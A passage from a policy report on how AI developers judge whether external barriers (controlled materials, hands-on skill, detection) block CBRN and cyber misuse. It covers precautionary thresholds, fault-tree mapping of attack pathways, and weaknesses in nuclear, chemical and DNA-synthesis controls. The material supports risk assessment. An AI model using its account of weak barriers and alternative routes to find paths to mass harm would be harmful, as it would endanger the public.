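A company can decide before testing begins that a danger is not worth tracking because a barrier remains. C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks* reports that OpenAI prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new and hard to reverse. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* adds that a capability must meet all five criteria. If nobody could realistically get the materials for a weapon, OpenAI could conclude that the risk is not plausible and not track it.

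Nuclear weapons are the most likely example of developers taking remaining barriers into account when choosing which risks to track. The first version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, tracked nuclear and radiological threats along with chemical and biological ones. The 2025 version tracks only biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Similarly, Anthropic's 2025 thresholds covered all CBRN weapons, as summarized in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), but the corresponding thresholds in its 2026 policy cover only chemical and biological ones. The difficulty of obtaining nuclear material would be a good reason for both changes, but that doesn't show it was the actual reason.

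Removing a danger from the list is riskier than lowering one model's rating. A company that rates a model Medium because of a barrier will normally reconsider the barrier when it rates the next model. Once the danger is off the list, nobody may be responsible for noticing that the barrier has weakened. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon avoid this problem for nuclear weapons by including them in their CBRN thresholds.

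Microsoft also uses barriers to decide what to test. Its experts identify "technical bottlenecks" in each scenario, and Microsoft uses these in its initial screening to rule out some scenarios. The screening consists of benchmarks for general abilities such as scientific reasoning and planning. If a model clearly lacks the reasoning that stage C requires, there is little point in running an expensive study of whether it can coach people through that stage. This works for barriers of knowledge and skill, but it doesn't show whether someone could get the input at stage B.

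xAI looks for the important steps in order to put safeguards there. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the company said it would "identify critical steps in major risk scenarios" and build several layers of safeguards into its models to hinder users at those steps. It kept this strategy in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), published that December. If stage C is critical, xAI can train the model to refuse help with it whether or not stage B is blocked.

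This strategy avoids the need to prove that an outside barrier holds, but it depends on finding all the critical steps. A company that considers stage B impassable might leave it unprotected, and the model could then help someone get through. xAI acknowledges in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026; version in force since June 2026) that it is difficult to anticipate everything the public might do with its models.

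### Three recent decisions

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the safeguards it required for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It called the decision precautionary because it had not determined that the model could provide this much help. It had ruled this out for its earlier models but could not clearly do so for Opus 4.

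This followed from a change Anthropic made in October 2024. According to the change log in its current policy, Anthropic replaced a fixed set of tests with a requirement for "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds". If the company could not make that case, it had to apply the safeguards. It could have argued that novices would still be unable to get the materials, but it would have needed evidence strong enough to show that the model was well short of the threshold.

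OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High for biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had acknowledged the previous month that access to laboratories and materials was still a barrier, but it evidently did not think this barrier was strong enough to justify a lower rating.

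The barrier might still affect how strong OpenAI's safeguards need to be. OpenAI says it evaluates the likelihood that severe harm "could actually occur in the context of deployment", taking its safeguards into account. It deploys a High model only after sufficiently reducing the risk, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. If stage B stops most groups, a filter that occasionally fails at stage C is less dangerous than if anyone could get the input. OpenAI could therefore rate a model High and still rely partly on outside barriers when deciding that the remaining risk is low enough.

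By September 2026, Anthropic was treating its threshold for known weapons (CB-1) as reached and its threshold for novel weapons (CB-2) as not reached, according to the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the report released with the model. Its models had probably passed CB-1 some time before. *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on an earlier system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had likely crossed it because the model could give specific, actionable information that saved even experts substantial time. This is evidence about the knowledge a model can provide, but weak evidence about whether a novice could obtain the materials.

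Treating CB-1 as reached requires relatively little new work from Anthropic because the safeguards already exist. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve the protections it introduced with Opus 4, which include filters for dangerous content and exemptions for trusted users. For CB-2, it plans to extend protections to a wider range of uses, and it recommends that the industry also defend models against well-resourced attackers. A mistaken finding that a model has reached CB-2 would therefore create more unnecessary work, which gives the company a reason to want better evidence.

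The wording of CB-2 also changed in May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the threshold previously concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, and that Anthropic considers the change a clarification. But the new version concerns replacing a world-leading specialist, which is harder than assisting a team that already has experts. A model could give such a team a lot of help and still fall below the new threshold, so verdicts from before and after May 2026 are not directly comparable.

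### "Cannot rule out" and evidence of enablement

The Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent decisions follow a "cannot rule out" standard, under which the company applies safeguards unless it has good evidence that the model does not meet the threshold. The alternative is to require evidence of enablement, applying safeguards only once there is good evidence that the model meets the threshold. The two standards lead to opposite decisions only when the evidence is unclear.

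Suppose a company runs a trial at stage C with 50 people in each group. Ten succeed with the internet alone, and 16 succeed with the model. The success rate is 12 percentage points higher with the model, but with so few people, the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 29. If the company considers a rise of 20 points dangerous, it has neither shown nor ruled out that the model is dangerous. It would apply safeguards under the "cannot rule out" standard and release the model without them under the enablement standard.

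The same difference applies to the input at stage B. If the company has to rule out the danger, anyone relying on the barrier must show that it holds, but if the company has to demonstrate the danger, anyone who wants to restrict the model must show that a group could get past the barrier. Barriers still matter under the "cannot rule out" standard, since strong evidence about stage B could rule out the outcome even if the model is excellent at stage C. But an AI developer will rarely have such evidence, because other people run the controls.

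A good argument for the "cannot rule out" standard is that nobody can ethically collect the most direct evidence that a model enables an attack. Gupta and colleagues say researchers must not let anyone carry out an attack plan outside a controlled setting. A company that insisted on proof would have to accept written plans and harmless laboratory tasks as substitutes, or wait for a real attack.

The standards also create different incentives. Under the enablement standard, a small or careless trial makes release easier because it is unlikely to produce a statistically significant result. The Amazon criteria carry some of this risk because they require the same improvement in two separate comparisons and correct for testing many measures at once. This guards well against false alarms but could miss a real effect. Under the "cannot rule out" standard, a careless trial fails to rule out the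 danger and the safeguards stay in place, so a company that wants to avoid them has a reason to test thoroughly.

One argument for requiring evidence is that the "cannot rule out" standard can cover too much. Almost any model with a good knowledge of biology might help someone, and there is always another scenario to consider. Unless a company says how small a probability counts as ruled out, the standard could eventually apply to every new model. Outsiders would then learn little from the rating about whether a model is dangerous or merely hard to test. Criteria fixed in advance make assessments easier to compare and, as Gupta and colleagues point out, stop a company from reinterpreting its results afterwards.

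Another argument is that companies can safely wait for evidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes biological, chemical and cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes when a company runs the model on its own servers, because small-scale misuse will probably be discovered first and the company can then withdraw the model. This argument is reasonable for harms that begin small, but much weaker for a biological weapon, whose first successful use might be the catastrophe. It does not apply to published weights.

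The "cannot rule out" standard seems the better choice for safeguards like those Anthropic applied to Opus 4, because the model stayed available and a company can make exceptions for researchers whom the filters obstruct. Withholding a model altogether has far greater downsides, so a company should have more than an unresolved doubt before it does that. The right standard also depends on the type of danger. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a new model. Cyberattacks require few controlled physical inputs, so there was no materials barrier that might have made a more lenient standard appealing.

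Google DeepMind uses "cannot rule out" in its threshold for models that might undermine human control, but not in its CBRN threshold. Its expected-harm measure can still produce similar results. In the earlier example of 1,000 groups, if assessors are 90 per cent confident that only one group in 10,000 can get the input, but see a 10 per cent chance that one in ten can, the model adds about 3,000 expected deaths. Nearly all of them come from the possibility that the barrier is weak. Assessors who calculate expected harm this way have to account for both the chance that a barrier holds and the chance that it doesn't.

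The table compares the six developers' rules and practice.

| Developer | Threshold for chemical and biological risk | Place of outside barriers | Result when the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Implied by "enables"; may also affect which risks it tracks and how it judges the likelihood of harm | Treated ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution |
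| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to create or obtain, and deploy, weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2: substitutes for scarce expertise in novel weapons | No separate rule; CB-2 assumes that expertise is the main barrier | Applied safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution; no stated default for CB-2 |
| Google DeepMind | Gives people with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale | Part of the estimate of expected harm; history of misuse can affect the mitigations required | Further analysis if a model may be close to the critical level; no stated default for CBRN |
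| Microsoft | High: meaningful uplift to experts with novel threats or medium-skilled people with known ones. Critical: uplift to experts with highly dangerous novel threats, or much lower barriers for low-skilled people | Assessors may count societal and institutional factors when setting the level | No stated default; executives decide on deployment |
| Amazon | Expert-level instruction that enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | Implied by "enable"; experts' estimates for the whole pathway in the 2026 criteria | No overall finding of uplift unless the model meets every 2026 criterion |
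| xAI | 2025 strategy: hinder users at the critical steps of major risk scenarios | May influence which steps xAI considers critical | Safeguards at critical steps do not depend on proof that the other steps are open |

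## Mapping the pathway and finding the steps that still block it

Whatever threshold a developer uses, its assessors need a map of the pathway before they can say that something blocks it. The map sets out what a particular actor would have to do, which steps have alternatives, and what makes each step hard. Without it, assessors may be able to show that a step is difficult, but not that the actor has to take it.

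### The actor and the stages

Mapping starts with defining the actor, because a stage that stops one group may be routine for another. A description such as "four people with no laboratory experience, $50,000 and a year" is specific enough for experts to assess and disagree about, whereas "an untrained group" is too vague.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) classify cyber attackers on an existing scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from hobbyist hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They combine each actor with a target and a type of attack. Their examples produced 560 combinations, so they chose mainly those with historical precedent and dropped the implausible ones. They also added some that AI might make possible for the first time. Those additions matter when checking for remaining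 barriers, because the historical record consists mostly of attacks that got past the old ones.

Next, the assessors list the stages by type, such as learning, obtaining inputs, laboratory work and use. For cyberattacks, they can borrow from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that chemical and biological threats have no equivalent. Each developer therefore has to draw up its own list, and outsiders may struggle to compare lists from different companies.

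Murray and colleagues generally split a stage until an expert can estimate each part, and leave out steps that would help the attacker but aren't necessary. If the map shows an optional step as a requirement, assessors may find a barrier there and conclude that the pathway is closed, when the attacker could skip the step. If a stage is split too finely, experts may each picture a different method when estimating the sub-steps, and their combined answers may not describe any attack that could really happen.

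### AND/OR trees

Engineers draw such maps using a standard method called fault-tree analysis. They start with an event they want to prevent and work backwards to the combinations of smaller events that could cause it. Jackson and colleagues trace its first large-scale use to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety in the United States. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the method for the US nuclear regulator, and NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) updated it. Security analysts draw similar diagrams called attack trees. *MATRA* (2026), for example, uses them to trace a harmful impact on an AI system back to the ways an attacker could get in. The events in a weapons pathway are the group's successes, rather than the equipment or staff failures that mostly make up a reactor's fault tree.

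Two kinds of junction, or "gate", connect the events. An AND gate requires everything beneath it, and an OR gate requires only one of the things beneath it. Suppose the group in the earlier example can get the controlled input by either of two supply routes, B1 and B2, and can replace the difficult laboratory work at stage C with a different method, stage E. The tree looks like this:

- The catastrophe requires all of the following (AND):
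  - A: learning the background science
  - B: obtaining the input, by either route (OR)
    - B1: the strictly controlled route
    - B2: the loosely controlled route
  - Production, by either method (OR)
    - C: the difficult laboratory work
    - E: the alternative method
  - D: using the finished weapon

This tree contains four complete routes: A-B1-C-D, A-B1-E-D, A-B2-C-D and A-B2-E-D. Engineers call each one a minimal cut set, a combination of events that produces the outcome and includes no unnecessary event. NASA's handbook suggests the name "minimal prevention sets" for the smallest groups of events that someone would have to stop to prevent the catastrophe. Here they are A alone, D alone, B1 with B2, and C with E.

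To call the pathway blocked, an assessor has to show that every step in at least one of those sets is impassable for the group. Showing that B1 is impassable isn't enough, and neither is showing that both B1 and C are, because the group can still go through B2 and E.

A fault tree needs to show explicitly how its AND and OR gates group the steps. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) illustrates fault trees with an AI disinformation campaign that disrupts an election. Its branches join convincing fakes AND a failure of human oversight OR targeted delivery OR amplification by a platform. Without brackets, a reader cannot tell whether the campaign needs the fakes or could succeed through targeted delivery alone, so a developer cannot tell whether protecting against the fakes would stop it.

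Assessors can draw the tree and find the prevention sets before they have any probability estimates, which is useful because few reliable ones exist. But in a fault tree each event either happens or doesn't, while most real barriers stop some groups and let others through. Assessors therefore have to decide what chance of success is small enough to ignore before they can say that a barrier blocks the pathway.

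### Four tests for a blocking barrier

A barrier should pass four tests before an assessor treats it as blocking:

1. It lies on every route to the outcome.
2. It holds for the actor in question.
3. The model does not itself lower it.
4. It will last as long as the model is available.

A barrier that fails a test may still make the catastrophe less likely, so assessors can count it when they estimate probabilities, but they can't treat the pathway as blocked.

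The route test is easy to fail when a stage can be completed in more than one way. Suppose the group has a 0.001 chance of getting the input through B1 and a 0.05 chance through B2. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.999 × 0.95, or about 0.949, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.051. An assessor who examined only B1 would report that 999 in 1,000 such groups are stopped, when about 51 in 1,000 could get the input.

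The strict control on B1 is still useful, because without it groups would use that route. But it cannot reduce the group's chance of completing the stage below 0.05, the chance of succeeding through B2. Closing B1 completely would reduce the overall chance only from 0.051 to 0.05, whereas making B2 ten times harder would reduce it to about 0.006. The assumption of independence hardly matters here, because the current overall chance is between 0.05 and 0.051 however the two routes are related.

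For the actor test, assessors must repeat the exercise for each kind of group on their list. A shortage of skill may stop four amateurs but not a group that can hire a specialist. Similarly, a limited budget stops being a barrier if a richer group becomes interested.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which tests models for dangerous knowledge, argues that some kinds of knowledge can make materials and equipment easier to get. This is its reply to critics who might object that those things are the "true" bottleneck in biology. Assessors therefore can't assume that a model leaves a materials barrier intact just because it can't supply physical objects.

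One model may also lower several barriers at once. NASA's handbook warns that a backup valve identical to the main one offers less protection than it seems to, since a single manufacturing defect could disable both. The skill barriers at stages C and D may have a similar weakness. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model's capabilities tend to improve together across the steps of an attack, so a model good enough to coach a group through C is more likely than average to be able to coach it through D.

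How long a barrier must last depends on how the model is released. If a company runs the model on its own servers, the barrier has to last only until the company could notice a change and restrict access, but if the weights are published, it has to last indefinitely. *The WMDP Benchmark* argues that today's bottlenecks in equipment and materials may not last, because laboratory automation and outsourcing are making biological work more accessible. Assessors should therefore say how long they expect a barrier to hold and what could end it sooner.

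### Types of barrier

Sorting barriers by type helps assessors predict which ones a model might weaken. The table gives the main types.

| Type | What the actor lacks | What a model might change |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit knowledge | Facts and methods that people can write down | It can supply much of this directly |
| Hands-on skill | Practised technique and judgement | It can coach and troubleshoot, but the user still has to do the work |
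| Materials | Physical inputs, some of them controlled | It cannot supply them, but its advice may affect which ones the group needs |
| Equipment | Instruments and machines | It can help people operate what they already have |
| Premises | Somewhere suitable to work | Probably little |
| Money | Funds for everything else | It can replace some paid expertise |
| Time | Enough months to plan, fail and try again | It can shorten planning and reduce the number of failures |
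| Detection | A way to work without anyone noticing | A group that needs fewer helpers has fewer people who might report it |

These barriers affect one another. Money can buy equipment, premises and sometimes skill, so a rich group may face only materials controls and the risk of detection. Secrecy makes other barriers harder to overcome, because a group that is hiding cannot easily ask for advice, recruit openly or order whatever it likes. An assessor who scores each barrier separately will miss both effects.

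### The debate over hands-on skill

Hands-on skill is the most disputed of these barriers. Much of the case for taking it seriously comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), she studied past weapons programmes, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, and found that collecting the right information and expertise was not enough. Success also depended on intangible factors that affect how people share and use knowledge. These factors also held back smaller programmes, such as those of South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and secrecy made the problem worse.

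She applies the argument to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. One of her examples is a Soviet anthrax weapon designed at one institute and produced at another site. The production staff had detailed protocols and samples but needed five years to make the weapon. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three more years of experiments. In her view, a model's instructions, like those protocols, leave out tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people cannot fully put into words, and a beginner can't tell when the instructions are wrong.

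The replies mostly concern how much of that know-how a model could provide. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. "Somatic" knowledge is physical, like the muscle memory of using a pipette, and AI may barely affect it. "Weak" tacit knowledge covers adjustments that people could describe but seldom write down, and "communal" knowledge comes from combining several fields. According to the paper, AI laboratory assistants could make weak and communal knowledge easier to acquire. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that models can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge and can troubleshoot in real time through video and audio.

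The two sides disagree partly because they use "communal" differently. Ouagrham-Gormley uses it to describe knowledge that a team develops by working together. No member has all of it, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. A model trained on many disciplines might replace a missing chemist or engineer, but it wouldn't give four strangers the habits of an experienced team.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reject the reliance on tacit knowledge more broadly. They argue that it gives developers a false sense of security, because models can explain in words the main elements of success in a technical project. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses. His case shows that the need for hands-on skill doesn't stop everyone, but it is weak evidence of how many people would fail, or of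 how hard it is to work with biological agents, which Ouagrham-Gormley describes as highly sensitive to handling and surroundings. Brent and McKelvey's evidence about models comes from dialogues, which can show that a model explains a task well but not that a beginner could then do it.

Active Site's trial of mid-2025 models tested beginners directly, and its inconclusive result gives some support to Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. But her historical cases predate AI systems that could help a group work out why an experiment failed. Since skill is one of the barriers a model is most likely to lower, assessors shouldn't count it as blocking unless they have tested whether it still blocks people using the model they are rating.

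She also points out that programmes can fail between stages. A product that works in a small experiment may spoil when a group tries to make more of it or prepare it for use. She criticizes current assessments for looking mainly at the design of an agent and ignoring what has to happen afterwards. Assessors can allow for this by giving each handover its own entry in the tree, with its own barrier. She also argues that export controls, besides denying materials, force a secret programme to combine supplies from different sources. These may not work well together, which requires further experiments and exposes gaps in skill. So an assessor who finds that a group could eventually get the input should also ask whether it would get a version it could use.

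### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks require few physical inputs. An attacker mainly needs a way into the target's systems, infrastructure to operate from, such as servers and accounts, and enough stealth to finish before defenders respond. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises developers to map the full sequence of steps in an attack, known as a kill chain, and find the ones that hold attackers back. It notes that these bottlenecks can occur at any stage.

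Assessors can also test cyber barriers more directly than most others, because a developer can build a realistic network with standard defences and let the model attack it. Under its 2026 framework, Meta may rate a model High if, within ten attempts, it completes an attack on a simulated corporate network without setting off any alerts. This tests access and detection together. Meta's separate test for single bottleneck steps identifies a model that removes one important barrier but cannot run the whole attack. For large-scale fraud, Meta designs tests around the biggest bottlenecks in criminals' current operations, such as the manual work of moving stolen money.

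A bottleneck is not always a blocking barrier. Murray and colleagues describe a study by Rodriguez and others that counts a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10 per cent of an attack's total resources. Suppose an attack has five steps that take 60, 20, 10, 6 and 4 hours. The six-hour step takes 6 per cent of the total, so it is not a bottleneck. If a model cuts the longest step from 60 hours to 6, the total falls to 46 hours, and the unchanged six-hour step becomes a bottleneck because it now takes 13 per cent. The measure is useful for finding where AI would save attackers the most effort, but not for finding what would stop them. For example, a licence application might take only an hour and still end the project if the authorities refuse it.

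Cyber barriers also have to withstand far more attempts. If a defence stops 99 attacks in 100 and a model lets one criminal try 100 similar targets, the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent and nobody reacts to the failures. A group that must obtain a physical input and work with it for months cannot repeat the process so easily, so a barrier with the same failure rate may be adequate on a biological pathway but nearly useless against automated attacks.

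### Who takes part and what they record

No single specialist can check a whole tree. The team needs people who have done the work at each stage, people who run the relevant controls, and people who know how real groups of the chosen kind behave. Meta says assessing some risks will require government officials because only they have the knowledge to do it. Frontier Model Forum also lists surveys, studies of comparable technologies, and tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through how an attack might unfold.

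Experts should write down their views before discussing them, so that the most confident person doesn't settle the matter. Murray and colleagues collect estimates this way. They also tested whether a reviewer was paying attention by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they gave him, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. One reviewer's result is weak evidence, but a developer could run the same check by adding a false barrier to a draft map and seeing whether anyone removes it.

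For each step, the record should list the barrier, the evidence for it, any test it fails or has yet to pass, who checked it, and when. The table shows a shortened version for four amateurs with $50,000 and a year.

| Step | Barrier | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Explicit knowledge | The model explains the science correctly | Fails: the model lowers it |
| B1 | Strict control on the input | Officials confirmed how it works | Fails alone: B2 is an alternative |
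| B2 | Loose control on the input | An old expert estimate of 0.05 | Unchecked |
| C | Hands-on skill | Amateurs succeeded in a trial with the model | Fails: the model lowers it |
| E | Equipment costing $400,000 | Current prices | Holds for this group, but C is an alternative |
| D | Skill in using the weapon | Expert opinion from before the model existed | Unchecked |

The group faces a barrier at every step, but the assessors cannot call the pathway blocked. They can see from the record that it is blocked only if B2 or D turns out to be much harder than anyone has yet shown, so those are the steps to examine next, and more work on B1 or E would be wasted.

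### How mapping fails

A team can easily map the route it knows best and forget the others. According to NASA's handbook, a fault tree covers only the faults its analyst considers realistic. Jackson and colleagues write that models built on a few chosen scenarios may give only a lower bound on the total risk. An incomplete map can still show that a danger exists, since one open route is enough, but it is much weaker evidence of safety because a missing route may have no barrier. Asking a second team to plan its own route before it sees the first map would catch some omissions.

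Teams can also design the whole map around one type of person. The Frontier Model Forum observes that cyber frameworks mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally give little coverage to highly skilled, well-funded ones, who may be able to do the most damage. An expert already has the skill that an amateur lacks, but may be short of time or colleagues. A map drawn for the amateur would show the model removing a skill barrier that the expert never faced, and would omit the barrier it removes for the expert, such as a shortage of time.

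The hardest mistake to notice is counting a barrier that nobody has checked. Biologists may assume that a supplier would refuse an order, while people who know the suppliers assume that the laboratory work is too difficult for amateurs. Each group relies on a barrier outside its expertise, so the map shows two barriers with no evidence for either. Assessors can avoid this by marking a step as open until someone with direct knowledge confirms the barrier.

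## How strong the materials barrier is: nuclear, chemical and biological cases

AI developers have to rely on governments, inspectors and suppliers to find out whether a materials barrier holds, and these sources know far more about some materials than others. States guard and keep count of nearly all the material that could go into a nuclear weapon. Many chemicals used to make chemical weapons are also ordinary industrial products. In biology, one of the main controls is a check companies make before filling orders for synthetic DNA, but few governments require it.

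### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, known as fissile materials. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent of the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, and concentrating that isotope requires an enrichment plant. Plutonium forms in reactors, and extracting it from spent fuel requires another kind of plant. These facilities are large and expensive, and so far only states and companies under close state control have run them.

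The barrier to obtaining highly enriched uranium depends on guards and accounting, not just scarcity, because the world already has more than a thousand tonnes of it, most of it left over from the Cold War. In countries without nuclear weapons, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that declared material is still where it should be.

The evidence that the materials barrier works in the nuclear case is good but incomplete. Since 1993, states have reported more than 4,000 incidents to the IAEA in which nuclear or other radioactive material went missing or left proper control. Very few involved highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and there is no public evidence that a terrorist group has obtained enough for a weapon. But when police have seized stolen fissile material, its owners had usually not noticed it was missing, so there may have been more thefts than have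 been reported.

Meta relied on the materials barrier in April 2026, when it called access to materials "a strong bottleneck to nuclear risk", unlike the expert information a model could provide. It listed nuclear and radiological risks among emerging dangers, which might be catastrophic but which it considers current methods too immature to evaluate. It has promised to keep asking experts "whether and how" to test for these risks, but has not committed to testing for them.

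Meta's argument is convincing when applied to a terrorist group but weaker for a government that already has reactors or an enrichment plant. Such a government may be able to produce the material itself. Its remaining problems are engineering and secrecy, and expert advice could matter for both. Meta says its threat scenarios include both state and non-state actors, but its statement about the bottleneck does not distinguish between them.

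OpenAI dropped its nuclear threshold in 2025 but kept nuclear and radiological threats as a research category, meaning it would develop threat models and tests for them without rating each new model. Its system cards from early 2025 suggest another reason a company might hesitate to give a rating, which is that it can hardly judge whether a model has revealed something important if the law prevents it from knowing what that would be. OpenAI had tested models' nuclear knowledge using only unclassified information, and said a full assessment would require help from the US Department of Energy.

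According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 covered nuclear weapons, but biology was "a major initial focus" because of the possible consequences. Anthropic worked on nuclear risks with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. In August 2025, they announced a filter that distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96 per cent accuracy in early tests.

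A filter like this makes sense even for a developer that trusts the materials barrier. Few legitimate users need help with weapon design, so blocking it does little harm, and the filter would still be in place if the barrier weakened. The barrier is a better reason to spend less on testing than to go without safeguards.

### Radiological weapons

Meta puts nuclear and radiological risks under one heading, but the bottleneck it describes applies only to nuclear weapons. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so it does not require fissile material. Hospitals, factories and laboratories in most countries hold radioactive sources for ordinary purposes such as treating cancer. An IAEA code of conduct asks states to license and track the most dangerous sources, but it is not legally binding, and some states apply it much better than others.

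A 1987 accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia shows how control of radioactive sources can fail. Scavengers took one from an abandoned clinic without knowing what it was, and the authorities learned of it only after people had fallen ill. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated.

The accident also suggests why many developers worry less about radiological weapons. It killed far fewer people than the thousands usually envisaged in frameworks, although contamination in a major business district could cause enormous financial losses. A developer may reasonably decide that the harm is too small to meet its definition of a catastrophe. But it should give that as its reason, because the argument about fissile material does not apply to radiological weapons.

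Amazon found overall uplift only for radiological weapons, which also supports treating the two separately. The experts' view of how hard the materials are to get may have contributed to this finding.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, prohibits making or keeping any toxic chemical for use as a weapon. Nearly every state has joined it. The treaty also sorts the chemicals of greatest concern into three lists, called schedules:

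- **Schedule 1** covers chemical weapons and close relatives with little or no peaceful use. States may make only very small amounts, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment.
- **Schedule 2** covers chemicals that have some peaceful uses but that industry does not make on a large scale.
- **Schedule 3** covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities for ordinary products.

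States must declare plants that work with more than set amounts of these chemicals, and international inspectors visit the plants. More than 40 governments also belong to the Australia Group, an informal arrangement whose members agree on which precursors (ingredients of chemical weapons) and equipment should require an export licence.

These controls work best against large military programmes. By July 2023, states had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, although Syria had used chemical weapons after joining the treaty in 2013. This record is much weaker evidence that the controls would stop small groups. The treaty mainly requires states to declare plants and international trade, and national law determines whether a domestic seller has to check its customers.

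The schedules can also be out of date. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a type of nerve agent that states did not add to the schedules until the following year. Using it as a weapon was already illegal because the general prohibition covers all toxic chemicals. Governments cannot withhold Schedule 3 chemicals from the factories that use them by the tonne, so they can only make misuse harder and easier to notice.

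Security at US chemical plants has weakened. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required about 3,200 high-risk sites to protect dangerous chemicals from theft and sabotage, and to check staff against the government's terrorist watchlist. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023 and had not renewed it two years later, so the agency in charge could offer only voluntary help. A developer should assume that the requirements are still suspended unless it can confirm that the law has changed.

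The agency says it found at least one security gap in more than a third of its inspections before the lapse. There is no public evidence that an attacker has exploited the lapse. Even so, an assessor who recorded "federal security standards" as a barrier in 2022 and copied the entry into a 2024 assessment would have been relying on rules that nobody could enforce.

### A group with money: Aum Shinrikyo

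The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows which barriers can stop a group that can buy most of what it needs. In March 1995, its members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult had great wealth, its own buildings, members with graduate training in science, and several years to work. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), one of the fullest accounts of the cult.

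A lack of materials did not stop the cult's chemical programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, and the cult could buy both chemicals and equipment. It had more trouble with production and delivery. It spent millions of dollars on a plant that never achieved the mass production the cult wanted, and its staff had repeated accidents. According to Danzig and colleagues, the cult also struggled to release its weapons effectively.

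Detection mattered too. After a newspaper reported in January 1995 that investigators had found chemical traces near the cult's compound, the cult got rid of much of its material. It then prepared the subway attack in a hurry because it expected a police raid. The rushed production and crude release probably prevented many more deaths.

The cult's biological programme failed entirely, partly because of its materials. In 1993, the cult released anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Scientists later identified the bacteria as a harmless strain used in vaccines. Danzig and colleagues conclude that chemical weapons are probably more accessible than biological ones to groups that want to kill large numbers of people.

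A single case cannot show how often such groups fail, and conditions have changed since 1995. Governments now control chemical precursors more tightly, so the cult might find them harder to buy today. But a model might supply some of the production skill it lacked, so an assessor should not take the cult's failures as evidence that a similar group with a capable model would fail.

### Biological weapons and DNA synthesis

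Inspectors can check whether any uranium is missing, but counting vials of living organisms gives much less assurance because the organisms reproduce. Governments restrict exports and license laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) point out in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that export controls have concentrated on lists of agents and sequences rather than on the process of making DNA.

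That process has become much cheaper. Anthropic describes the old difficulty of getting materials as a "passive" defence and argues that cheaper synthesis, standard kits and widely available equipment are making acquisition "less of a bottleneck". It gives no measurements of how far the barrier has fallen. Still, the trend is a good reason not to use experience from the 1990s to estimate how hard stage B, getting the controlled input, would be today.

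Companies make synthetic DNA from sequences that customers supply, and researchers use it for work such as developing vaccines. In the screening process that ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes, the company compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer seems suspicious, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. It needs both checks because a sequence that would be alarming in a stranger's order may be routine for a vaccine laboratory.

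**United States.** The government published voluntary guidance in 2010. In April 2024, it made federal life-science funding conditional on buying from suppliers that screen, as explained in the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies. In May 2025, President Trump ordered OSTP, the White House science office, to revise or replace these rules within 90 days. The replacement took 18 months, during which *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) described the way forward as uncertain.

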